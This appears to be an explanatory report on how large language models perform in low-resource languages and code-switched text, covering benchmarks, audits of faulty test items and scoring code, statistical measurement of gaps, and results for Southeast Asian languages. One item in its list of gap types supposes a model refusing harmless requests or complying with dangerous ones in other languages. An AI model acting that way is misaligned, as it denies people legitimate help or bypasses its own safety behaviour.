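# How well large language models work in low-resource languages and code-switched speech

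## The languages, the models and the kinds of gap

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned to continue text by training on a very large amount of it, which lets it answer questions, translate, summarise and write code. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. They accept input in many languages, but their answers tend to be better in English, Mandarin and a few other well-documented languages than in languages with little digital text. Accuracy also often falls when a speaker mixes two languages.

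Even one language reaches a model in several forms. A parent in Delhi might put the same request in any of these ways:

- English: My son has had a fever for two days. When should I take him to a doctor?
- Hindi in Devanagari, its standard script: मेरे बेटे को दो दिन से बुखार है। उसे डॉक्टर के पास कब ले जाना चाहिए?
- Hindi in Latin letters: Mere bete ko do din se bukhar hai. Use doctor ke paas kab le jana chahiye?
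- Hindi mixed with English: Mere bete ko two days se fever hai. Doctor ko kab dikhana chahiye?

*Romanised text* is text written in Latin letters in a language that has another standard script, such as Hindi typed in Latin letters. *Code-switching*, which many papers call code-mixing, is the use of two or more languages in one conversation or sentence. The line between switching and borrowing is not sharp. "Doctor" appears in all four versions because Hindi borrowed the word long ago, whereas using "fever" in place of *bukhar* is a switch.

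Romanised and mixed writing are common. *Anuvani-LID* (Fernandes and Choudhary, 2026), a study of software that identifies spoken Indian languages, cites earlier research that found mixing in about 17% of Hindi–English social-media posts. People who mix the two languages casually mostly type in Latin letters, according to *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026). A test in unmixed Devanagari therefore covers only part of what a Hindi speaker will type. *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (Sheth, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 327 studies, concluded that most LLMs still struggled with mixed input.

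### How one model comes to serve many languages

Before a model processes a text, a component called a tokeniser cuts the text into *tokens*, units that are often parts of words. The model itself is a large set of adjustable numbers, its *parameters* or weights, which turn a sequence of tokens into a probability for every possible next token. *Pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, sets those numbers. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the training procedure adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make this average penalty smaller:

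$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Pre-training penalises the model heavily when it gives a low probability to the token that comes next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this stage as taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which can continue text but does not yet behave like an assistant. *Post-training* then teaches the model to follow instructions, converse and refuse, partly by showing it sample answers and partly by rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify.

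This procedure doesn't require a separate part for each language. If the training text covers many languages, the total penalty is a weighted sum, $\sum_\ell w_\ell L_\ell(\theta)$, where $w_\ell$ is the share of tokens in language $\ell$. All the languages affect the same $\theta$, and a language with a tiny share directly influences it very little. Developers can raise a small language's share by repeating its text, or leave the shares as they are on the web. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model whose base dataset keeps the web's shares for text in 1,811 languages, although its developers filtered for quality in only the 20 with the most data.

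Shared parameters also make *cross-lingual transfer* possible, which means that a model can use knowledge or skill learned in one language when it works in another. A model that learned from English pages when a child's fever needs a doctor may be able to say so in Hindi. Most disputes in this field center on how complete this transfer is, because if it were complete, a shortage of Hindi text would hardly matter once the model had learned Hindi grammar and vocabulary.

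Many voice systems first identify the language being spoken and then choose a recogniser for it. Fernandes and Choudhary give the example of a Maithili call sent to a Hindi recogniser, which degrades all later processing. An LLM that reads typed text doesn't have this step, and it processes a sentence that changes language halfway as a sequence of tokens, like any other sentence.

A *general model* is trained for many languages and uses, without a regional focus. A *regional model* is built or adapted for the languages of one country or region, such as SEA-LION for Southeast Asia or Sarvam for India. Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025) describes typical regional efforts as covering 10 to 20 languages, while the large general models aim for 100 or more. Few groups can afford to pretrain a model from scratch, so many take an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download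 and adapt, and put it through *continued pretraining*, which is further pretraining on text in the chosen languages. Any improvement has to be measured against the model they began with, called the *starting model*.

### What "low-resource" counts

A *high-resource language* has abundant digital text and test data, while a *low-resource language* has little usable digital text or test data, however many people speak it. Some low-resource languages are village languages with a few thousand elderly speakers, but others have tens of millions of speakers. Bhojpuri had 50.6 million in India's 2011 census, more than Kannada or Malayalam, and about 68 million Indonesians use Javanese as their everyday language at home.

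FineWeb2 is a public collection of non-English web text that Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) built from almost 100 snapshots of the web archive Common Crawl. Its 80 largest entries include Welsh, Basque and Latin, but not Javanese or Bhojpuri.

Hindi is far better off than either, but it still has far less text than English. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA and the Indian research group AI4Bharat, compares the 11.17 billion Hindi words in FineWeb2 with the more than 14 trillion English words in FineWeb, its English counterpart, a gap of over 1,200 to one. The ratio is rough because the two collections were cleaned differently and the Hindi figure covers only text in Devanagari, which excludes Romanised Hindi, but no plausible correction would close the gap. Population doesn't explain it either, since Finnish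 has around 5 million speakers and 20.3 billion words in FineWeb2. That is roughly 4,000 words per Finnish speaker, compared with 21 per Hindi speaker, based on the 528 million first-language speakers of Hindi in the 2011 census.

The amount depends on who publishes on the web and in which language. Daniel Gerszon Mahler, in the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, put English at nearly half of all web addresses in August 2026 and found that languages of low- and middle-income countries were underrepresented even when they had hundreds of millions of speakers. When Penedo and colleagues sorted Common Crawl by language, they classified about 40% of documents as English.

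Stanford HAI says the data for low-resource languages is poor and unrepresentative as well as scarce. The problem can be severe for the languages with the least data. In FineWeb2, 1,320 of the 1,868 combinations of language and script draw more than half their documents from Bible or Wikipedia sites, mostly Bible sites. A model trained on such a collection would see a lot of scripture and very little about subjects such as illness.

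Researchers do not agree on which languages count as "low-resource". *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 papers, found that the most common criterion was a lack of data, which could mean raw text, labelled examples or test sets. Papers also cited a lack of money, software, trained linguists or native speakers. *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021) criticises researchers for applying the label to tasks in Chinese, Japanese and Bengali. Although some papers call Bengali low-resource, *IndicTrans2* (2023), a translation project, puts it in class 5 for resources, the same as Hindi. It puts Maithili, which has 13.5 million speakers, in class 1.

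Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, also label languages inconsistently. *DEEPSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) presents a new benchmark for Southeast Asia that classes Filipino as high-resource and Malay as low-resource, yet FineWeb2 holds about four times as much Malay text as Filipino. The NVIDIA and AI4Bharat paper lists Odia and Nepali among its twelve "high-resource Indic languages", which can only mean high-resource by Indian standards. An average over "low-resource languages" is therefore of little use unless the reader knows which languages it includes.

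### The languages

This report mainly covers the 12 Southeast Asian languages that Han and colleagues tested and the *Indic languages*. It uses "Indic" for the languages of India that benchmarks cover, which are mostly the 22 scheduled languages, those listed in the Eighth Schedule of the Indian Constitution. The language families and scripts below follow Han and colleagues for Southeast Asia and Fernandes and Choudhary for India.

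| Family | Southeast Asian languages (script) | Scheduled languages of India (script) |
|---|---|---|
| Austronesian | Indonesian, Malay, Javanese, Sundanese, Filipino, Cebuano, Ilocano (Latin) | none |
| Tai-Kadai | Thai (Thai); Lao (Lao) | none |
| Austroasiatic | Vietnamese (Latin); Khmer (Khmer) | Santali (Ol Chiki) |
| Sino-Tibetan | Burmese (Myanmar) | Bodo (Devanagari); Manipuri (Meetei, Bengali) |
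| Indo-Aryan, a branch of Indo-European | none | Hindi, Marathi, Nepali, Maithili, Dogri, Sanskrit (Devanagari); Konkani (Devanagari, Latin); Bengali, Assamese (Bengali-Assamese); Gujarati (Gujarati); Punjabi (Gurmukhi); Odia (Odia); Urdu (Perso-Arabic); Kashmiri, Sindhi (Perso-Arabic, Devanagari) |
| Dravidian | none | Tamil, Telugu, Kannada, Malayalam (each its own) |

A language's family doesn't determine its script. Hindi and Urdu share a colloquial form but use different scripts, while Hindi and the unrelated language Bodo use the same one. Both family and script matter to a model. Related vocabulary may help transfer between languages but may also cause confusion, and a script that is rare in the training text can make even a widely spoken language take more computation to process.

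In the 2011 census, 96.7% of India's 1.21 billion people had a scheduled language as their mother tongue. But the census labels are administrative, and "Hindi" covers 56 mother tongues, including Bhojpuri, so a benchmark can include all 22 scheduled languages and contain no Bhojpuri. Another 99 languages are not scheduled, and published results for "Indic languages" don't cover their speakers. *Language Resources and Technologies for Non-Scheduled and Endangered Indian Languages* (2022) describes most of these languages as having next to no language technology or funding for it.

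### The kinds of gap

A model may serve Hindi speakers worse than English speakers for any of several reasons, which can occur separately and need different remedies.

1. *Understanding.* The model misreads the request. Han and colleagues traced some failures on Ilocano arithmetic problems to the word *lawas*, which means "week" in Ilocano and "body" in Cebuano; the models' working drifted into health and bodies.
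2. *Knowledge.* The model reads the request correctly and lacks the fact, or produces it only when the question comes in English. Facts that are mostly written down in the local language, such as how a district hospital admits patients, are at particular risk because there may be no English source to transfer from.
3. *Reasoning.* The model has the facts and goes wrong in the steps between them, as in a word problem with several stages.
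4. *Fluency.* The content is right, but no native speaker would put it that way. Annotators for *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* found that models asked for mixed Bengali and English often wrote bookish Bengali that nobody speaks.
5. *Answering in the right language or script.* The parent who types Romanised Hindi may get Devanagari back, or English. The same annotators saw many models put Devanagari into mixed text where people would use Latin letters throughout.
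6. *Safety behaviour.* A model may refuse a dangerous request in English and comply with it in another language, or refuse a harmless one because it misjudged a word. A model that works as a content filter may miss abuse in Romanised text.
7. *Price and speed.* Providers commonly charge by the token, and a model produces its answer token by token. Researchers measure the difference by *relative fertility*, the number of tokens a text needs in one language divided by the number its English translation needs. A language with a relative fertility of 3 pays about three times as much for the same content even if every answer is perfect.

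Some test sets are designed to keep a few of these gaps apart. *Indi-RomCoM* (2026) gives models Romanised mixed instructions in Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Tamil, across seven tasks in reasoning, understanding and content moderation. Most scores separate the gaps less clearly. In one of Han and colleagues' tasks, the model must copy its answer word for word from a passage. Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Thai have their own numerals, and models often gave the number in Western digits although the passage used the local ones. A strict check for copied text counts this as an answer that is not in the passage. An apparent failure to understand Khmer can therefore be partly a failure to write Khmer digits, which is a much smaller problem for most users and perhaps easier to fix.

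The gap between English and low-resource languages depends on the model, the task and the language together, so there is no single "gap for Khmer" or "gap for GPT". Han and colleagues found differences along all three. On school arithmetic, the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B scored 93.2% in English and averaged 36.2% in the eight languages they class as low-resource, while Gemini 3.7 Flash went from 99.2% to 96.4%. Gemini's drop also varied by task, from 0.4 points in science questions to 6.2 in reading comprehension, though the two tasks use different scoring rules, so only the broad contrast counts. Results also varied by language within a task. Gemma 3 27B averaged 83.6% in arithmetic over the eight languages but scored 68.8% in Ilocano.

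Scores also depend on where the test questions come from. DEEPSEA is a *parallel benchmark*, which has the same questions translated into several languages. A lower score in Lao therefore cannot come from a different choice of questions, but it can come from the translation or from questions that suit another country. A *native benchmark* uses questions first written in the language tested. These fit local life better but have no English version for comparison. One set of questions can be both native and parallel, as DEEPSEA's science questions are. They come from Indonesian school and university-entrance material, so they are native for Indonesian, and professional translators then produced the versions in Javanese, Khmer and the other languages.

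## How to measure a performance gap between languages

Suppose a health service in Cambodia wants to know whether a model will serve Khmer speakers about as well as English speakers. Measuring the difference takes seven steps, and their order matters because a mistake in an early step makes every later number unreliable.

1. Check that the model can identify and write the language at all.
2. Choose the tasks that its speakers need.
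3. Choose parallel and native benchmarks for those tasks.
4. Audit the questions and the scoring code.
5. Run the model under the same conditions in both languages.
6. Compute the gap and its uncertainty.
7. Have native speakers read what the model writes.

### Check that the model can use the language

Asking a model which languages it supports is a poor way to find out. Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, put that question to five models in 20 different English wordings. They then asked each model to write a sentence in every language it had listed, and ran the sentences through GlotLID, a program that identifies the language of a text. The number of languages depended heavily on the wording:

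| Model | Listed under at least one wording | Also confirmed by GlotLID | Confirmed under all 20 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 187 | 134 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 187 | 140 | 33 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 183 | 134 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 41 | 35 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 18 | 17 | 9 |

The one language that Llama 4 Maverick listed every time was English.

A long list didn't predict usable output either. The researchers tested the models on up to 203 languages, with stories, conversations, translation, programming and longer pieces of writing. In the longer pieces, for the languages with the fewest resources, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stayed in the requested language 89% of the time although it had listed only 18 languages. GPT-5.4, with its 187, managed 74%. Models also denied abilities they had. Claude Opus 4.6 answered "No" to the question whether it could write or speak Acehnese,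 a language of northern Sumatra, and then correctly translated an Acehnese sentence about a child's first day at school. (Another example in the paper is weaker than it looks. GPT-5.4 seems to deny knowing Tagalog, but the question named the language only by a database code, Q34057.)

Users also cannot count on a model to decline tasks it cannot do reliably. Mukherjee and colleagues allowed models to refuse such tasks, but the models still attempted more than 94% of requests in most cases, and they were right much less often than that.

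For a single language, a few dozen ordinary requests are enough to check whether a model replies in the right language. A language identifier can sort the replies, but a speaker should confirm a sample. When Mukherjee and colleagues tried the identifier GlotLID on text whose language they knew, it gave exactly the right code 81% of the time, though it did no worse on the languages with the fewest resources. An identifier also doesn't measure quality, so a clumsy or factually wrong reply in Khmer still counts as Khmer. A model that often replies to Khmer in Thai has already failed, so there is no need for its exam score.

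### Choose the tasks that speakers need

A farmer asking about a crop disease and a clerk summarising a letter need different things from a model, and a single "multilingual score" may not show how well it meets either need. *SEA-HELM* (Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues, 2025) shows one way to choose what to test. It is a suite of tests for Filipino, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese, built with native speakers involved at each stage. It covers standard language tasks such as summarisation and translation, following instructions and holding a conversation, grammar, culture, and safety.

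The native speakers also helped remove tasks that made no sense. An English test of instruction following may ask for an answer in capital letters, but Thai and Tamil scripts have no capitals, so the team dropped such instructions. Where the English test required a particular letter to appear a certain number of times, the team required a number instead, because letter counts are hard to apply to non-Latin scripts.

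In this test, a model loses marks if it follows an instruction but answers in the wrong language. Susanto and colleagues multiply its accuracy by the share of answers in the right language, so a model that follows 80% of Thai instructions and answers in Thai 90% of the time scores 72%. The combined score works well for ranking models, but someone choosing a model should also look at the two numbers separately, because adding a line to the prompt might fix the answer language but wouldn't fix failures to follow instructions.

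A suite like this tests models in each language with whatever data exists. Its Filipino sentiment questions come from a dataset on Philippine elections, and its Thai ones come from an unrelated dataset. If a model scores ten points lower in Filipino than in Thai, the reason may be that the Filipino dataset is harder.

### Parallel and native benchmarks

Parallel benchmarks solve this problem by using the same questions in every language. A well-known source is MMLU, an English multiple-choice test in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou et al., 2024) provides a version in 42 languages, with professional translations for 14, crowdsourced ones for 11 and machine translations for 16. It includes Indonesian, Malay, Filipino, Vietnamese, Hindi, Bengali, Telugu and Nepali, but not Khmer, Lao, Thai or Burmese.

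A Hindi score on this translated test can be compared directly with the English one, but it doesn't show whether the model knows anything about life in India. Singh and colleagues had annotators review 2,850 of the English originals and found that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Among the questions that required geographic knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe, so a model can earn a good Hindi score partly by knowing American history. Model rankings also shifted more on the culturally sensitive questions, where the 14 models changed rank an average of 5.7 times relative to the mixed sample, compared with 3.4 on the neutral ones.

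Native benchmarks use questions originally written in each language. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) contains 197,243 questions in 44 languages from exams in 52 countries, including university entrance papers, medical and legal licensing exams, and driving tests. Only 34.4% of the questions are on subjects whose answers are the same everywhere, such as mathematics and physics. A score on these exams shows how well a model handles what people in a country have to know. But subtracting a score in one language from a score in another doesn't isolate the effect of language, because a German driving test and a French history paper also differ in content.

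Sample size limits native tests as well. The standard version of *INCLUDE* has at most 550 questions per language. With 550 questions and 80% accuracy, each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so two languages can differ by four points by chance alone.

The two designs can be combined. For *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) gathered more than 220,000 native questions in 91 languages and had GPT-5.5 translate every one into English. They also sorted the questions into four types:

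- *Region-agnostic*: the answer is the same everywhere, as in physics.
- *Region-conditional*: the answer depends on the country, as with a speed limit.
- *Region-anchored*: the question is about a place, but the answer is documented worldwide, as with a major historical event.
- *Region-embedded*: the answer is mostly found in local sources, as with folk practices or a traditional instrument.

GPT-5.5 also assigned these labels and agreed with human annotators on 76% of a sample, so small differences between the types deserve little weight. But the four commercial models scored an average of 14.5 points lower on region-embedded questions than on region-anchored ones, a large difference that a translated American test would barely detect.

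Less expectedly, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored higher in the original languages (79.7%) than on the English translations (71.2%), while the small open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B scored higher on the translations (47.0%, against 34.7% in the original languages). Gemini may really be better in the original language on local questions, since a fact learned in Tamil may be easier to retrieve in Tamil. But it also did 5.6 points better in the original on region-agnostic questions, where local knowledge should not matter. That may be because the translations damaged some questions or because the model had seen some of the original exams in training, so these scores don't establish that Gemini is generally better in other languages than in English. A translated test can understate performance in the language it was translated into, including English.

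An evaluation therefore needs a parallel test to measure the size of the gap and a native test to check whether the model knows enough to be useful. If only one is possible, the choice depends on how the model will be used. A parallel test might suit a mathematics tutor, and a native test might suit a model that gives advice on local benefits.

### Audit the questions and the scoring code

Published benchmarks contain errors, which are more common in some languages than in others. The fullest recent evidence is in *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*, an October 2026 paper from NVIDIA and AI4Bharat that reports audits of two existing Indic benchmarks and a set of new translations.

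**MILU.** This benchmark takes its questions from Indian examinations. Because it is largely native, one might expect few problems, but the auditors found thousands of faulty rows:

| Fault in MILU | Rows dropped | Rows repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete question | 2,234 | 37 |
| Translation defect | 525 | 482 |
| Missing figure or passage | 480 | 0 |
| Malformed question | 172 | 232 |
| Duplicate options | 156 | 0 |

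Some questions referred to a missing chart. Others offered answers such as "statements 1 and 3" without including the statements. A model can only guess at these, however good its Hindi. The auditors removed 3,567 rows, repaired 751, and released the result as MILU-1.5. All three models they ran on both versions scored between 1.4 and 1.6 points higher on MILU-1.5.

The gain was similar across models, so it hardly changes which one looks best. It does change comparisons between languages, because scores rose most in the languages with the largest share of faulty entries. Errors in the test had caused part of the models' apparent weakness in those languages.

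*IndicIFEval* (Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check, such as "use this word twice" or "write three paragraphs". It has about 800 examples in each of 14 Indic languages, some translated from English and some generated from Indic texts. Native speakers checked the prompts, and the team adapted the checking programs to Indic scripts. Comparisons with English use 321 prompts that annotators approved in every language.

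The prompts held up fairly well, but the checkers did not. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat corrected 3,188 rows:

- In 2,171, the program silently failed to enforce an instruction.
- In 531, it failed to recognise where a word in an Indic script began or ended.
- In 379, it replaced the letter it was supposed to count with a random Latin one.
- In 107, it checked something other than what the prompt had asked for.

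The word-boundary fault is easy to reproduce. Hindi पानी ("water") ends in a vowel sign, which Python's standard pattern matcher does not count as part of a word. A whole-word search for पानी can therefore miss it in a sentence that contains it. If the instruction was to avoid the word, every answer then passes, including those that use it. Jayakumar and colleagues found that models were much better at avoiding forbidden words than at including required ones. Avoiding a word is easier anyway, but a checker that can't find the word would exaggerate the difference.

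None of these faults produced an error message, and the program returned a normal-looking score each time. The natively written part of the benchmark had substantially more flagged rows than the translated part. A simple precaution is to write ten answers by hand in the script being tested, five that obey the instruction and five that don't, and see whether the checker classifies them correctly.

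**Translated questions.** The third audit examined English tests translated by a strong LLM. The translations were mostly fluent, but some changed the question. In ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, a translation may weaken the word "except", which reverses the correct answer. The genetic symbols *RR*, *Rr* and *rr* can become identical in a script without capitals. In MBPP, a set of programming problems, "substring" and "subsequence" may be translated as the same everyday word, although they call for different programs. The model sometimes corrected a mistake in the English original, so the two versions no longer matched.

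To catch such faults, NVIDIA and AI4Bharat wrote separate translation instructions for each benchmark and had an LLM grade every translation against a pass mark of 98. On the first attempt, 89.8% passed. A model then corrected the rest, and 48.5% of those passed the second grading. The number of items with major or critical errors fell from 1,721 to 170.

The translations were now nearly clean by the automatic measure, but native speakers who reviewed a random 20% of the accepted items judged 26.9% of them invalid, meaning that the translation had not kept the meaning and purpose of the original. They also reviewed every item that the automatic grader still rejected, and 54.8% of these needed changes. A rejected item was therefore only about twice as likely to be faulty as an accepted one, which makes the grader a weak quality filter.

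Reviewers judged 95.9% of the Nepali items valid, but only 49.2% of the Urdu items and 46.6% of the Tamil items. Some of that spread may come from stricter reviewers, but it would still be very risky to take a Tamil score from the unreviewed items at face value.

A question counted in the 26.9% figure may still be answerable. Common faults included technical terms left in English or spelled out in the local script instead of translated, which a model can often work around. Several open-weight models score above 95% on the suite's translated mathematics problems, which would be impossible if a quarter of them were unanswerable. The released version includes the reviewers' corrections, but only for the items that people read. If that sample was representative, roughly a fifth of the suite still contains a fault of some kind.

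Localising a test can matter as much as translating it accurately. *Marco-Bench-MIF*, an earlier study of 30 languages cited by Jayakumar and colleagues, found that testing with machine-translated instructions understated models' accuracy by 7–22% compared with localised ones.

### Run the model under the same conditions

The two runs being compared should differ only in language, which is hard to arrange because even the language of the instructions around a question can affect the score. When Romanou and colleagues kept the *INCLUDE* questions in their original languages and changed only the instructions to English, Aya Expanse 8B's score rose from 37.2% to 46.0%, while GPT-4o's fell from 77.3% to 76.3%. An evaluator should use the instruction language that users will encounter and report which one it was.

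Output limits can also create a false gap. Romanou and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens for answers with step-by-step reasoning. In a language with a relative fertility of 3, that limit allows about a third as much text as in English, and the model may reach it before giving an answer. The scorer must also accept local digits and option letters unless the task requires a specific form.

Most models generate text with some randomness, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Running the English set twice is an easy control that shows how many answers change when the language stays the same.

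### Compute the gap and its uncertainty

Suppose the health service now has 1,000 audited questions, each in English and Khmer, and runs its model on both versions. The numbers here are invented.

| | Khmer right | Khmer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English right** | 790 | 110 | 900 |
| **English wrong** | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| **Total** | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is 90% in English and 82% in Khmer. The 860 questions with the same result in both languages cancel out, so the gap depends only on the 110 that the model got right in English alone ($b$) and the 30 that it got right in Khmer alone ($c$):

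$$d = \frac{b - c}{n} = \frac{110 - 30}{1000} = 0.08$$

To find the uncertainty, score each question +1 if only the English answer is right, −1 if only the Khmer answer is right, and 0 otherwise. The gap is the average of these scores, and its standard error is

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{133.6}}{1000} \approx 0.012$$

or about 1.2 points. An approximate 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors either way, from 5.7 to 10.3 points. Had the service used 1,000 unrelated questions in each language, the same accuracies would have given a standard error of 1.5 points. Pairing helps because a hard question tends to be hard in both languages. If several questions share one passage, they are not independent and the true uncertainty is larger.

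When accuracy is 82% for Khmer speakers instead of 90%, the error rate is 18% instead of 10%, so they get 1.8 times as many wrong answers, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.5 to 2.1. Over 10,000 questions, that is 1,800 wrong answers instead of 1,000. A manager who hears only the accuracy figures may conclude that Khmer speakers get nearly the same service. If wrong answers cause the harm, the ratio of error rates is more relevant than the 8-point difference.

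The ratio can mislead as well. A fall from 50% to 42% is also 8 points, yet errors rise by only a sixth, and the model is bad in both languages. When accuracy is near 100%, the ratio becomes large and unstable. Gemini's drop from 99.2% to 96.4% in school arithmetic, mentioned earlier, is 2.8 points but means 4.5 times as many errors. On a test of 250 questions, an English error rate of 0.8% would be two mistakes, and one more English mistake would cut the ratio from 4.5 to 3. Reporting both accuracies and the number of questions lets readers work out either measure.

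The four cells also suggest possible causes of the model's errors. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou et al.) uses the same split. The 70 questions that the model missed in both languages suggest missing knowledge or difficult reasoning, which better Khmer would not fix. In the 110 questions it got right only in English, the model could solve the problem, but something went wrong in Khmer. The 30 it got right only in Khmer may reflect luck, a poor English version, or knowledge that the model retrieves more easily in Khmer. Guessing makes these causes harder to identify in multiple-choice tests, since a model that can't read a four-option question is still right a quarter of the time on average.

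The standard error accounts for chance in which questions were in the test, but not for bad translations. Suppose reviewers found 50 broken Khmer versions, all among the 110. Removing them would leave 950 questions and a gap of 3.2 points, well outside the original interval. Reviewers should therefore check questions without seeing the model's answers. If they check only the questions the model failed in Khmer, they will look for reasons to excuse its failures and miss the broken questions it happened to get right.

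### Read what the model writes

All the measurements described so far could come from a test that the model answers with single letters, and a model can do very well on such a test without writing any Khmer.

*Round-trip translation* is an inexpensive check on writing. The model translates a text out of English and back, and a judge compares the result with the original. Since both texts are in English, the judge doesn't need to be good at the other languages. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, April 2026) applied this check to 200 English texts, ranging from scientific abstracts to slang. Each text went through eight separate chains of four languages before returning to English, which made 1,600 tests per model. An LLM judge deducted 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, and the pass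 mark was 80.

The pass rates showed gaps between languages that often have similar exam scores. For Gemini 3 Flash, 93.0% of texts passed on the chain through Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese and Tagalog, 95.5% on the chain through Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Punjabi, and 40.0% on the South American chain, which includes Quechua and Guarani. For the open-weight Gemma 4 31B, the pass rates on the same three chains were 92.5%, 90.0% and 4.0%.

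Skorobogat and colleagues also compared benchmarks with ratings from LMArena, a website where people vote on models' answers. The round-trip scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with those ratings, compared with −0.26 for *INCLUDE* and −0.09 for MT-AIME24, a translated mathematics competition. They concluded that the usual multilingual benchmarks measure reasoning and factual recall instead of language ability.

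That conclusion is too broad. The correlation is based on six model variants, and with six items, 0.94 means that the two rankings differ by one swap of neighbours. The comparison covered Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish, so it provides no evidence about Khmer. The correlation also describes differences between models. A model that is good at mathematics will score well on a mathematics test in any language, so its raw score is a poor guide to its Thai. But a paired gap compares the same model's scores in two languages, which removes most of its general mathematical ability from the result.

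Round-trip translation also has limitations. When a chain of four languages fails, the result doesn't show which language caused the failure, so for Khmer a direct trip from English to Khmer and back is more useful. The Khmer may still be stiff or rude, and translating it back into English can hide this. A model could also pass easily by leaving part of the text in English, so the test needs to check that the intermediate text is in Khmer.

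### LLM judges

The other inexpensive option is to have an LLM grade the Khmer answers directly. In English, strong LLM judges have matched human preferences more than 80% of the time. In low-resource languages, the judge may have the same weakness it is supposed to detect. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of 33 papers, warns that judges often overestimate performance in these languages. It also found that most of the studies relied on a single judge and only one combined the verdicts of several.

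A judge may also favour a language outright. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that some judges choosing between two answers almost always preferred the English one, even when the question was in another language. Such a judge would penalise a model for replying in Khmer to a Khmer speaker, and can skew a comparison between a regional model that answers in the local language and a general one that switches to English.

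*BabelJudge* (2026) tests a judge by damaging a copy of a good reference answer and asking the judge which version is better, once in each order. The undamaged answer is better by construction, so the test needs no human labels. If the judge's choice changes with the order, it is responding to position. A judge that fails in Khmer is unfit for grading Khmer, but passing shows only that it can detect deliberate damage. It may still accept bookish phrasing that a speaker would find odd. The NVIDIA and AI4Bharat grader, with its pass mark of 98, shows that a threshold can look strict and still be far from a native speaker's opinion.

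### Native speakers

Two speakers of the language should independently read each answer in a sample, without knowing which model wrote it or how an automatic judge scored it. They should come from the group that will use the system, because a university translator in Phnom Penh may approve of Khmer that a rural patient finds hard to follow. The sample must be random and include answers that the automatic test marked as correct.

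A small sample is still useful if the evaluator reports the uncertainty. If readers find serious faults in 10 of 100 answers, the true rate is probably between 6% and 17%. That estimate is precise enough to rule out a model for medical advice, but not to choose between two similar models.

Raters should judge separately whether the content is right, the language is natural and the tone suits the situation. In the NVIDIA and AI4Bharat review, native speakers edited 60.3% of the Nepali items even though they judged 95.9% valid. A form with a single box for "acceptable" would not have shown how many items needed editing.

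## How models perform in Southeast Asian languages

Several parallel benchmarks cover the main Southeast Asian languages, but most test a single skill, such as translation or sorting texts by topic. DEEPSEA, which Google Research published in October 2026, tests five. Han and colleagues started from existing datasets and paid professional translators to fill in the missing languages. The benchmark has 250 school mathematics problems, 735 science questions and 1,190 questions on reading passages in English and in each of the 12 other languages. Models also translate 997 English texts into each language and summarise English articles in one sentence.

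The high-resource tier consists of Thai, Indonesian, Vietnamese and Filipino. The low-resource tier consists of Burmese, Cebuano, Ilocano, Javanese, Khmer, Lao, Malay and Sundanese. In the table, the mathematics score is the percentage of correct answers. The reading score, F1, measures word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer, from 0 to 100 (best). The translation score comes from MetricX, a Google program that estimates how serious the errors are, from 0 (best) to 25.

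| Model | Mathematics (English / high / low) | Reading (English / high / low) | Translation from English (high / low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2 / 96.5 / 96.4 | 87.9 / 85.2 / 81.7 | 2.4 / 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8 / 96.4 / 95.4 | 87.1 / 84.3 / 80.3 | 2.6 / 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.4 / 93.3 / 92.8 | 73.8 / 68.1 / 65.8 | 2.4 / 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.0 / 91.7 / 83.6 | 85.5 / 79.9 / 73.9 | 2.9 / 6.1 |
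| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.2 / 78.3 / 36.2 | 71.9 / 48.5 / 37.9 | 8.2 / 17.6 |

In mathematics, Gemini 3.7 Flash does as well in the low tier as in the high tier. Its errors rise 4.5-fold from English to the low tier, as noted earlier, but that is only about seven more wrong answers out of 250 in each language. Bad translations could account for all of them. Reviewers judged 90.75% of a sample of the mathematics translations accurate, so roughly one problem in eleven may be flawed, a larger share than Gemini gets wrong.

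Faulty translations can't explain much of the gap for weaker models. Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, scores 12 points lower in the low tier than in English on the same problems. Gemini solves 96.4% of them, so unanswerable questions can hardly account for more than three or four of those points. In science, Llama 3.1 8B falls from 52.0% in English to 24.5% in the low tier, about the same as guessing among four options.

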